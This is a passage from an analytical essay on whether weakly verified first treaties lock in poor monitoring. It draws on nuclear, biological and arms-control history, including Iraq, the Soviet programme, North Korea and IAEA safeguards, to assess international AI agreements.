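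His example of a young technology is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed the field's possible military uses but have not adopted specific rules, and decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity mostly restate existing duties. A few industrialised countries and China dominate the research. The United States has resisted rules that might weaken its companies' intellectual property or burden them with risk assessments. Countries that do little research ask for access to the technology or protection from it.

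These two cases give the theory only limited support. Rabitz offers them as illustrations. He finds no lock-in in synthetic biology so far, so that case can support only the claim that early rules are shallow. The claim that later rules stay weak rests on nuclear power alone. For that case, Rabitz has to argue that states would have agreed on better oversight if there had been no lock-in. The scholars he cites show that better oversight would be useful, but not that governments would have accepted it. One of them, Kamminga, blames the nuclear industry, whose preferences shaped the core of the regime. An industry with that much influence might have kept inspectors out even without the early guidelines.

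The IAEA's safeguards against nuclear weapons began with a right to inspect, and the agency later gained wider access to sites. Its work on nuclear safety began with guidance, and safety monitoring is still weak. The technology and the agency are the same in both cases, so entrenched technology can't by itself explain the difference. The contrast fits the critics' view that parties tend to keep the kind of monitoring they start with. It also fits a simpler explanation: governments worry more about a neighbour building a bomb than about the safety of its reactors.

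For other technologies, Rabitz's theory predicts that governments will turn existing guidance into law but leave monitoring largely unchanged, even after a disaster. If inspectors of a mature technology gained far more access than its early guidelines provided, that would count against the theory. Rabitz places AI at the early stage, where its effects are deeply uncertain and research is concentrated in a few places. But his theory gives governments little reason to wait for better terms, because AI can become entrenched even without a weak agreement.

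### Public demand after a signature

Governments seldom admit foreign inspectors without pressure, and signing a treaty can relieve that pressure. Ministers can say they have dealt with the problem, newspapers turn to other subjects, and campaigners find it harder to raise money for a second treaty than for the first. The usual example is the 1963 test ban, after which public alarm about fallout faded while testing continued underground.

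Some politicians have used arms control proposals to deflect demands for arms control. At the Geneva summit of 1955, the United States proposed Open Skies, under which the two superpowers would photograph each other's territory from the air. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, reports that John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, supported the plan to divert public and allied pressure for arms control. Meanwhile, the United States could continue an arms race in which it was doing well.

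But Open Skies was only an offer, which the two governments did not adopt. If an offer alone can reduce public demand for a strong treaty, then refusing to sign a weak one does not preserve that demand. Ten years of talks about strict inspections might tire the public just as much. A treaty can also sustain demand by giving campaigners a forum and a standard to cite, as the oil pollution treaties did for environmental groups.

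If signing a treaty does use up public demand, press coverage, petitions and questions in parliament should fall more steeply after a weak treaty than after talks that fail. The comparison is needed because public interest in most subjects fades anyway. Monitoring should also improve mainly after an accident or scandal revives that interest. The claim would look wrong if campaigners regularly won support for inspectors by pointing to a treaty that lacked them.

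### Officials who prefer to leave a treaty alone

Officials may resist amending a treaty even when most of them think the change would improve it. In *Treaty Stasis*, Brian Israel (2014) explains why, drawing on his experience as a lawyer at the US State Department but writing in a personal capacity. Once a treaty is open for amendment, any member can demand other changes in return for its consent. Some members will not ratify the result, which leaves different states under different rules. Officials can avoid these risks by handling a new problem through guidelines, resolutions or deals between the few countries involved.

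His example is outer space. States concluded four widely accepted treaties between 1967 and 1975. A fifth, the Moon Agreement of 1979, had only 13 parties by 2014, none of them among the most active spacefaring states. The United Nations committee that drafted all five has produced only non-binding texts since 1979. The main treaty had 103 parties in 2014, so 52 of them would have to accept an amendment for it to take effect, and it would apply only to those that accepted it.

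Brian Israel thinks this stability is often healthy. In 1986 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted principles on observing the Earth from satellites, even though the subject was divisive at the time. States would have joined a new treaty only gradually. But informal texts work best when everyone is willing. A guideline does not get an inspector into a building whose owner objects, so monitoring is among the hardest things for officials to improve informally.

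He also observes that the states most comfortable with leaving a treaty alone are those that rely on it most for their own activities. This is a problem for monitoring, because these states often have the most to inspect. Under an AI agreement, they would probably be the countries with the largest data centres.

This kind of inertia comes from a treaty's success, though, and officials have little to protect in a vague accord that nobody relies on. The inertia should be greatest in old treaties with many members, and weaker where technical rules are in an annex that the parties can change separately. Government archives offer a more direct test. If the mechanism is real, they should contain records of officials opposing inspections because they feared reopening the treaty, including in countries that were otherwise willing to accept inspections.

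### The first access rules as a ceiling

A first agreement changes what happens if the next talks fail. Consider a reluctant state that would ideally accept three inspections a year and judges any other number by its distance from three. Without a treaty there are no inspections, so the state would accept up to six, which is as far from three as zero is. Now suppose a first treaty provides for two inspections a year. Those continue if the next talks fail, so the state will reject anything above four. A partner that wants more inspections could have got six by holding out, but can now get only four, which is lock-in in the strict sense.

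Supporters of a weak start expect experience to change what a state wants, which the example leaves out. If two years of harmless visits raise the reluctant state's ideal from three inspections to five, it will accept up to eight, more than holding out would have achieved. With these numbers, the weak start does better than holding out if it raises the state's ideal by more than one inspection above what it would otherwise have become. In general, the ideal must rise by more than half the number of inspections in the first treaty. A very weak first agreement therefore does little to limit later monitoring, but it also gives the parties less experience that might change their minds.

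Holding out has a price too. In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible deals, each preferring a different one, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one of them gives way. He finds that the longer they expect the agreement to matter, the harder they bargain. If neither side gives way at once, the average delay is

*D* / [*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)],

where *D* is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal, *r* is the rate at which leaders discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' yearly costs of having no agreement. The benefits of cooperation add up to 1 a year. If *D* is 1, each side's cost is 5 and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the average delay is one year. If they discount it by 2 per cent, it is five years. Fearon does not expect a long standoff every time, and states that can offer each other compromises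 may settle sooner.

This creates a difficulty for both sides of the dispute. If governments believe that the first access rules will never be strengthened, they will bargain over them as if they were permanent, and the first agreement will be neither quick nor easy. Agreement will also be difficult if reluctant governments believe the supporters' promise that a small first step leads to inspectors, because they will resist that step. A weak agreement is easiest to sign when the reluctant side expects no stronger monitoring to follow. In Fearon's model, states also agree sooner on short-lived terms, which suggests that an expiry date would make a first agreement easier to reach.

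The US-Soviet record offers only weak support for the idea that a weak first agreement puts a ceiling on later monitoring. SALT II, like SALT I, had no inspectors. But the Soviet Union had refused inspectors long before either agreement, because it expected them to spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied this, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev compared an inspector to a mouse in a room with some cheese: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." That suspicion is enough to explain why neither agreement had inspectors. The INF Treaty of 1987 did include inspections, which a firm ceiling would have ruled out.

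There would be clearer evidence of a ceiling if a government cited an old treaty to refuse access it had once been ready to grant. The same would be true if two governments admitted each other's inspectors under a new treaty on one weapon but refused them under an old treaty on a similar one.

### Weak treaties where monitoring was never possible

A weak treaty and decades of weak monitoring can also have a common cause. Fearon's model includes the time that each side needs to detect and answer cheating. If the two sides share the benefits equally and one violation ends cooperation for good, they can sustain an agreement only if

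*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)],

where Δ is the time needed to detect and respond, *a* is the yearly gain from undetected cheating, *z* is each side's yearly benefit from cooperating, and *c* is its yearly cost once cooperation has ended. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.5 a year to each side, its breakdown costs 1, undetected cheating brings in 10, and the discount rate is again 10 per cent. The agreement can last only if each side can catch and answer a violation within about a year and a half.

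If detection takes longer than that, both governments expect the deal to fail, so neither has a reason to negotiate seriously. Fearon expects them to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. Twenty years later, an observer might blame the vague treaty for the lack of monitoring, even though monitoring was never possible.

Fearon's account of the Cold War fits this explanation fairly well. In the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused inspectors and there were no satellites to replace them, talks were mostly propaganda. Reconnaissance satellites arrived in the early 1960s and made it possible to bargain over the limits in SALT I. The two sides then argued mainly about which missiles to count and how many each could have. The monitoring tools came before the serious agreement, which is the reverse of the order that supporters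 of a weak start expect.

The two explanations predict different outcomes once good monitoring tools become available. If a lack of tools was the obstacle, serious talks should begin within a few years, whatever the old treaty provides. If the treaty itself is the obstacle, monitoring should stay weak even though most parties would like to use the tools. The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor test because it is still unclear whether inspectors could verify compliance.

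Historians applying this test can't simply trust the reasons governments gave. Fearon notes that American military leaders who cited poor monitoring when they objected to arms control often simply disliked the terms. Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. A government that thinks it is winning has little use for better monitoring, with or without a treaty. For AI, a test may come around 2030, if by then states can verify the computations that run in each other's data centres. If they have the tools and a weak agreement but still do not negotiate stronger monitoring, lock-in will be a more plausible explanation than it is today, although a leading country that preferred to keep racing would behave the same way.

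## The argument that the weak phase shelters cheating and gives violators standing

A weak phase can do damage even if strong monitoring eventually follows. Critics say that honest parties hold back during this phase while cheats press ahead, which shifts power towards whichever government is least willing to keep the agreement. They also say that membership protects cheats, who can point to a clean record, buy technology that suppliers would refuse to outsiders, and count on others to assume good faith when something looks wrong.

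A state's cheating does not by itself prove either claim, because a government set on a weapon may build it whether or not it has signed an agreement. One-sided restraint did harm only if the agreement led the honest side to give up something it would otherwise have kept. Membership protected the cheat only if it provided something, such as a reactor or a few more years without interference, that the cheat could not have got as an outsider.

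### The fear that treaties lull democracies

Americans were making the first claim by the 1960s. Michael Krepon collects examples in *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). At the Senate hearings on the 1963 test ban, the strategist Robert Strausz-Hupé warned that the treaty had encouraged the idea that détente was arriving step by step. Norman Podhoretz, a conservative editor, later argued that strategic arms treaties with Moscow would bring "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side", as he thought the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had done.

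The Joint Chiefs of Staff had the same worry about the test ban. They asked for safeguards, the Senate insisted on them, and the United States went on to conduct more than 700 underground tests. So a democracy can sign a treaty without relaxing, at least when its generals attach conditions to their support. In this case the conditions included a great deal of the testing that the treaty still allowed, so the treaty brought much less restraint than campaigners had hoped for.

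### Dodge and Hochberg on China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply the argument to AI. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think China wants AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that the rule of law will make Americans obey a treaty while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese organisations do not. The second is that it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware that runs them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They see the same pattern in how Germany behaved under the Versailles Treaty and how the Soviet Union behaved under the nuclear treaties.

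They think better inspectors would not help, because arms control counts weapons and caps the number, whereas the same AI model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They add that an honest party ends up knowing less than a cheat, because it stops studying the systems that a treaty restricts and the cheat does not. They also warn that cooperation spreads technology. Under Atoms for Peace, the American initiative of 1953 to share civilian nuclear know-how, some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. They would prefer the United States to develop AI as fast as it can, deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and press its allies to do the same.

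Part of this argument does not depend on cheating. A treaty that capped AI models at today's American level would stop American companies at once, but Chinese companies only when they had caught up. China could therefore gain from the cap while obeying it, and even perfect verification would not prevent that. This objection does not apply to a treaty that stopped each side at its own current level, which would preserve the American lead if both obeyed.

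Versailles fits this argument poorly. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that the other parties knew about the German violations and lacked the political will to respond. Stronger verification would have told them little they didn't already know. The example is evidence against agreements that nobody intends to enforce, however well verified.

Their own policy also has a monitoring problem. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating where servers with restricted chips were going, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations tried to use such chips through cloud services. A government that could trace chips well enough to keep them out of China would already have some of the tools to verify a chip agreement. Denial does have the advantage of not needing China's consent or limiting what American companies build.

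Others read the nuclear record the opposite way. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the nuclear order imperfect but remarkably successful, because few countries acquired the weapons, nuclear powers fought no direct wars with each other, and nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945. But that order also included alliances, early-warning systems and export controls, so it is hard to tell how much the treaties contributed. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) favour arms control for AI and observe that the leading AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. That would make it riskier to wait for good verification.

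A participant in unofficial US-Chinese talks writes in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about AI risk. Chinese leaders who shared those concerns would have a reason to want limits that work. But CISS is part of a Chinese university, and experts who attend such talks may know little about what their own government is doing in secret, as most of the government did not know in the Soviet case.

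### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised not to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germ weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the British draft had provided for on-site verification, but that the text the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated left it out. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of a programme that dated from 1928. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities and violated the convention from the time it took effect in 1975.

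The violation lasted at least 17 years and came to light when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, repeatedly denied that it existed. A presentation by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, recounts that Ken Alibek, an official in the programme, delivered the draft of one Soviet reply to a deputy foreign minister, who told him that "none of what is written here is true".

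Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and that September Russia agreed to give the Americans and British access to its military laboratories. Its negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to do this until they ended in 1996. The three main military sites were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

It is unclear how much the Soviet Union gained from all this. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and could have started mass production within a year of an order. But its realistic targets were Europe and China. It could not deliver the agents to any part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of germ warheads on intercontinental missiles.

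The United States held back while the Soviet Union went ahead, but American restraint began before the treaty. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, more than two years before the convention, and American officials thought the weapons lacked military usefulness. The convention may have made his decision harder for a successor to reverse, though there is little sign that any successor wanted to.

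The convention also seems to have had little to do with the Soviet decision. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, identifies six factors behind it. The old programme gave advocates an institutional base, and a large civilian industry offered cover. Leading scientists wanted money for modern biology and knew they could get it by promising weapons. The armed forces wanted any new technology the West had, and the General Staff thought germ weapons could be decisive in a war with the United States or China. Finally, the leadership expected to keep the programme secret.

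Only the last of these involves the convention. Secrecy let Moscow appear compliant, but Moscow also gave up any deterrent value that openly held weapons would have had. The expansion would probably have happened without the convention. If Washington and London had insisted on the inspections in the British draft, there would probably have been no convention, and so no broken promise for them to complain about in 1990.

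Some Soviet participants appear to have assumed that the United States was cheating too. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former scientists from the Soviet programme, all of whom had been required to attend KGB briefings about a supposed American programme. Some found the briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks military scientists and planners might have believed what they heard, although senior intelligence officials would have known better.

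American agencies had encouraged the mistake. After November 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its work. The White House learned of this early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the messages did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The Central Committee papers he cites never mention them, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they reveal little about what leaders believed in 1971.

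To the extent that such suspicions mattered, weak verification had a drawback that critics of cheating tend to overlook, because an honest party had no accepted way to prove its honesty. Even inspections might not have proved it. When Soviet officials toured former American germ weapons buildings in August 1972, the head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. A later suspicion was that the United States had moved the work to universities and companies, which no visit to a military site could disprove.

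### Iraq's secret nuclear work before 1991

Iraq ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. It promised not to seek nuclear weapons and put its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting. Inspectors visited the facilities Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Those facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992).

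The claim that membership protects a cheat fits Iraq much better than the Soviet Union, because Iraqi planners counted on membership from the start. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza 1998) describes a plan from the early 1970s to buy complete nuclear facilities abroad. These would be under safeguards, which Iraq believed it could defeat. Otherwise, it would secretly build copies of the facilities. Khidhir Hamza wrote the plan himself before he defected. France sold Iraq a reactor in 1976, and an Italian company equipped a laboratory in 1979.

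Hamza said that ratifying the treaty "made our nuclear-power cover stories internationally acceptable" (quoted in Reinckens, 2000, *Saddam Still Pursuing Nuclear Weapons, Says Iraqi Scientist*). He was promoting a book at the time, and he also said that Iraq was only months from a workable bomb, which searches after the 2003 invasion showed to be wrong. His account of the 1970s is easier to believe, since the sales did take place. The IAEA itself had technical cooperation projects in Iraq until the United Nations imposed sanctions in August 1990 (IAEA, 1991).

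Iraq's good standing was of limited use to it. Israel did not rely on the inspections and bombed the French reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Iraq was still a treaty member with a clean record, but it tried to buy another reactor and had realised by 1985 that nobody would sell it one. It turned to producing its own bomb material in plants that it hid from the IAEA. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers between 1981 and 1991 and was worth $5 billion to $10 billion.

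Iraq was still using its record as a treaty member in 1990. In January it had the IAEA circulate the *Statement By the Iraqi Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the Twentieth Anniversary* (1990), which marked two decades since it ratified the treaty. In August, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders secretly ordered scientists to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel within six months. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the Iraqis planned to take the fuel after the routine inspection in November.

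The inspectors came that month and accounted for all the fuel. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, reported the result to Parliament on 4 December 1990 (Hansard 1990). On 11 December he declined to seek a report on the inspection's reliability because the government had confidence in the IAEA's procedures (Hansard 1990). The inspectors were right about the fuel, but their finding gave a false picture of Iraq. By November 1991, Hogg acknowledged that Iraq had got around the safeguards (Hansard 1991).

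The programme came to light only after Iraq lost a war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, but they still needed intelligence photographs and persistence. Iraqi authorities kept one team out of a military camp for three days, by which time the equipment it was looking for had gone. The team found it days later in a convoy of nearly a hundred heavy vehicles leaving another camp. In July Iraq declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. It had also secretly made a few grams of plutonium. Australia's delegate told a 1991 IAEA meeting that using a safeguarded facility to make the plutonium was a special concern.

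Iraq did not get a bomb. Albright and Hamza judge that in early January 1991 it was between a few months and a year from building a nuclear explosive, and further from building one that would fit on a missile. Its own enrichment plants were years from supplying enough material. Official findings published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, also describe major progress on the weapon but significant remaining hurdles.

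Without the treaty, Iraq would probably have found it harder to buy from France and Italy in the 1970s, though perhaps not impossible, since India and Pakistan obtained reactors without joining. Membership was less useful for the much larger effort of the 1980s, which relied on hidden plants and secret purchases. The inspections also had some benefit for other countries. For years Iraq had fuel from which it might have made a bomb, but it left the fuel alone until it faced a war, perhaps because inspectors would have noticed the loss. The IAEA has said that Iraq could not have carried out most of its hidden work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had the wider access they obtained after this failure.

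Critics still raised the complaint about standing after Iraq's programme had ended. When China was planning to sell Iran a power reactor, the Wisconsin Project, an American group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, told Congress that the IAEA was providing "the necessary political cover" by promising to inspect the reactor. The director of the CIA had already told Congress that Iran intended to make nuclear weapons.

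### North Korea under the Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and promised to agree on safeguards within eighteen months. According to History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006), no one objected when it missed the deadline, which is a clear example of presumed good faith. When IAEA inspectors eventually took samples, they found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea then announced that it would leave the treaty, and the crisis ended only when it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in October 1994.

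According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea froze its working reactor and its plutonium plant and stopped building two much larger reactors. In return it was promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, but North Korea did not have to let them investigate its past activity until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete. Verification was therefore strong at the known plutonium sites but weak everywhere else. The reactor project fell years behind, and the full inspection never happened.

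In 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015), Jeffrey Lewis writes that American intelligence did not know whether North Korea's hidden stock of plutonium was a few grams or a few kilograms. At worst, it was enough for one or possibly two weapons. Nobody outside North Korea has established the amount since. The Agreed Framework delayed disclosure, but North Korea had been ready to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than reveal the amount, so the United States probably would not have learned it by refusing to sign.

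North Korea also began a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. Evidence on when it began is thin, but an encyclopedia entry, *Agreed Framework*, puts the start in the mid- or late 1990s. If so, the programme had run for roughly three to seven years when American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002. Inspectors were only at the frozen sites, so the officials had learned of the programme from intelligence on North Korean purchases.

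People still disagree about whether this broke the agreement. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, American officials said it violated both the letter and the spirit of the agreement, because both states had pledged to pursue a peninsula free of nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers enrichment outside the agreement's scope. *Did North Korea Cheat* questions how much credible evidence Washington had in 2002. Lewis thinks North Korea clearly violated what both sides expected but largely kept its promises about plutonium.

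The Bush administration chose to end the deal. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". The oil shipments stopped in November 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that the country had no nuclear weapons in 2000, four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020, all with high uncertainty.

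The freeze kept North Korea from producing a large amount of plutonium. The CIA estimated in 2002 that the working reactor could produce about 6 kilograms a year and the two unfinished ones about 275 kilograms. Over eight years, the freeze therefore prevented the production of about 48 kilograms from the working reactor alone, more than the 37 kilograms North Korea declared in 2006. The US defence secretary, William Cohen, said in 1998 that without the agreement North Korea would already have a number of weapons (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 1998). The American diplomat Thomas Hubbard put the figure at up to 100 by 2003. That estimate makes sense only if North Korea would have finished the other two reactors quickly. It never finished them after the freeze ended, though that may be partly because they had sat idle for eight years.

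North Korea might have pursued enrichment without any agreement, but the freeze may have encouraged it, because a government blocked from one route to a bomb has more reason to try another, and enrichment was easier to hide. If so, the agreement replaced a large, visible danger with a slower one. According to the Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*, enrichment would have taken a decade to become a real threat, while the plutonium bomb took only a few years. The United States faced both dangers after the agreement collapsed.

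### Harms from the agreements and harms from intent

None of the three agreements made these governments want weapons. The Soviet programme was more than forty years old when the convention opened for signature, and North Korea was already making plutonium before 1994. Iraq's programme began a few years after it ratified the treaty, but Hamza traces the programme to the Arab defeat by Israel in 1967. Without the agreements, these governments would probably still have tried to build most of what they built in secret.

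False reassurance was the harm that came most clearly from an agreement, and Iraq is the strongest case. Inspectors who visit only declared sites will keep reporting favourably on a state that cheats elsewhere, and ministers will quote their reports. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it produced no such reports. As with a false baseline, a little monitoring can be worse than none, unless the inspectors also publish what they could not inspect. An AI agreement that allowed visits only to declared data centres would carry the same risk.

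Membership also partly explains Iraq's easier access to foreign technology in the 1970s. In North Korea's case, the agreement can be partly blamed for the unanswered question about old plutonium, and perhaps for the turn to uranium. Blame for the loss of the freeze is harder to assign. North Korea gave its opponents in Washington their reason to end it, but the Bush administration could have kept the freeze and bargained over enrichment separately, as Lewis thinks it should have. He also suspects that a Democratic administration might have let the agreement fail under the same pressure. An agreement that covers only one route to a weapon may not survive the discovery that the partner has taken another.

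This list of three known violations also cannot include cheating that nobody discovered, or governments that dropped their plans because they had joined a treaty. The cases therefore show how sheltered cheating works, but not how common it is.

The evidence for harm from one-sided restraint is much weaker. The United States had already given up germ weapons when it signed the convention, and under the Agreed Framework it and its partners provided oil and construction work rather than giving up weapons. This is no reassurance about AI, because a limit on frontier AI would require the leading country to give up something it badly wants. None of the three agreements required that, so they barely test what Dodge and Hochberg fear most.

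## Agreements whose monitoring grew stronger

Monitoring became much stronger after a limited start in at least three fields: civilian nuclear power, military exercises in Europe and nuclear testing. In each, the decisive step came more than ten years after the first arrangement and soon after a larger event, such as a war or a change of policy in Moscow. That event might have led to the step even without the earlier agreement.

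### Nuclear safeguards before 1991

The IAEA began by inspecting single reactors. In 1959 it drew up procedures for one research reactor in Japan, which ran on Canadian uranium supplied through the agency. It used the experience to draft general rules, which its board approved in January 1961. They covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, and only where the agency had helped to supply the reactor or its fuel, or where the governments involved had asked for safeguards. The rules therefore allowed a country to run an uninspected reactor beside an inspected one.

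*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how coverage widened over the next decade. The agency completed its rules for reactors in 1965 and extended them in 1966 to plants that reprocess spent fuel and in 1968 to plants that make new fuel. A new measure, such as surveillance, could first appear in an agreement with one state and then be included in later ones. Some governments had doubted that such a system could work, but they grew more confident with experience.

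This decade looks more like a ratchet than any later period, because each step led to the next without a scandal to force it. But the growth of the nuclear industry explains much of the increase in monitoring. Countries that exported reactors wanted to know what the buyers did with them, and some had sent their own inspectors before the IAEA took over the work.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever had supplied it. Nearly 50 states spent 82 meetings writing a model agreement for these comprehensive safeguards, and the IAEA's board approved it in 1971. The model gave the agency the right and the duty to see that safeguards covered all such material in a country. But its detailed procedures mostly let inspectors check only what the country had declared.

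Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) describe the gaps in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written for the US Department of Energy. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. The procedures did not apply to uranium in its early stages, such as ore concentrate. A state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so it could lawfully build almost the entire plant in secret. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but officials came to see this as confrontational. Before 1993 the agency had carried out only one, in Romania, where the government requested it to clear up what its predecessor had done.

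For twenty years the inspectors' equipment improved much faster than their access. Inspectors got computers, automatic measuring instruments and systems that sent data from a plant to the agency. Carlson and colleagues, who are safeguards specialists, think the agency was fortunate to have this time to lay the groundwork for what came next. A critic of weakly verified first agreements could reply that the gaps in monitoring stayed open throughout.

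The critic can also cite evidence that habits formed under the first rules held monitoring back. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the interests that led to compromises in the 1971 text later led to practices that were weaker than the text allowed. For example, the agency had a continuing right to check whether a plant still matched its declared design, but rarely used it. After this weak start, inspectors stopped using some of the rights they already had.

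### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had exploited nearly all of these gaps. It had done hidden work next to the inspected buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre and made more than 100 tonnes of ore concentrate that it did not have to report. It had also imported specialised equipment that the suppliers did not have to report, and it was building large plants that it did not yet have to declare.

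The inspections that followed the 1991 Gulf War let the IAEA try new methods. Inspectors wiped surfaces with cloths and sent them to laboratories, which analysed single particles of dust. The mix of isotopes in a particle can reveal that someone has enriched uranium or separated plutonium nearby, even after the equipment has gone. Until then, only national intelligence services had used this technique, known as environmental sampling. The IAEA also began to accept intelligence from governments, which it had avoided before. Its board was "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues, when staff showed it American satellite photographs of suspected waste stores in North Korea.

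The agency began with reforms it could make under the existing agreements. In 1992 the board asked states to provide design information much earlier and reaffirmed the right to special inspections. In 1995 it accepted environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access. Measures that seemed to need new legal authority went into a separate text, the Model Additional Protocol. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated it between July 1996 and April 1997, and the board approved it in May 1997.

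Under the protocol, a state must declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts and its exports of specialised nuclear equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site. They can also ask to visit other places when the state's declarations seem inconsistent, and they can take environmental samples there. Governments that worried about the cost to industry won concessions. The agency had proposed that states report both imports and exports and that inspectors verify them, but the protocol requires routine reports only on exports and provides no systematic verification of them. It also leaves out equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

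The shock of Iraq is the most obvious explanation for all this. Mayhew (2023) calls the protocol "a reactive step" and argues that much of the evolution of safeguards has been reactive. Rosenthal and colleagues list more causes, including American leadership, steady work by IAEA staff, and the nuclear powers' willingness to accept at least some of the measures themselves. Iraq's defeat had also left it unable to influence the debate. None of these causes suggests that two decades of limited inspections would have led to wider ones without a scandal.

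But the reforms that followed the scandal built on existing agreements and institutions. The 1971 model already covered all nuclear material, so the board could treat some reforms as a better use of existing rights. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a study of how states negotiated the 1971 model, holds that the board's 1992 decisions reaffirmed what the drafters had intended. Lawyers have disagreed about how far those rights went, and the blog post *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) is part of that dispute. The agency also had inspectors and a board that met regularly, and it could add a protocol to the agreement each state had already signed.

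Moscow's 1992 admission that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention was a similarly large shock, but that convention had no inspectors or laboratories to build on, and it still has no inspectorate. Nuclear material is easier to detect than germ weapons work, so existing institutions do not fully explain the difference. The contrast nevertheless suggests that a scandal is more likely to strengthen monitoring where some monitoring already exists.

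Holding out for the protocol's terms in 1971 would probably not have worked. Rosenthal and colleagues think the system needed some of the limits at the time to be affordable and technically sound. The IAEA did not yet use particle analysis, which became one of the most powerful tools of the 1990s. A better option might have been to use the agreements of the 1970s more fully.

### How far the protocol has spread

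The board had approved 46 additional protocols by mid-December 1999, according to the IAEA. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had protocols in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Two more states followed in 2026, according to the EU. In 2020, Carlson and colleagues counted 63 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and nuclear facilities to inspect, and 54 of them had a protocol in force.

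The agency's work has also grown. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, took nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. But a protocol doesn't immediately lead the agency to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It has reached that conclusion for 75 states, and the EU says it is still evaluating 63 others that have both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol.

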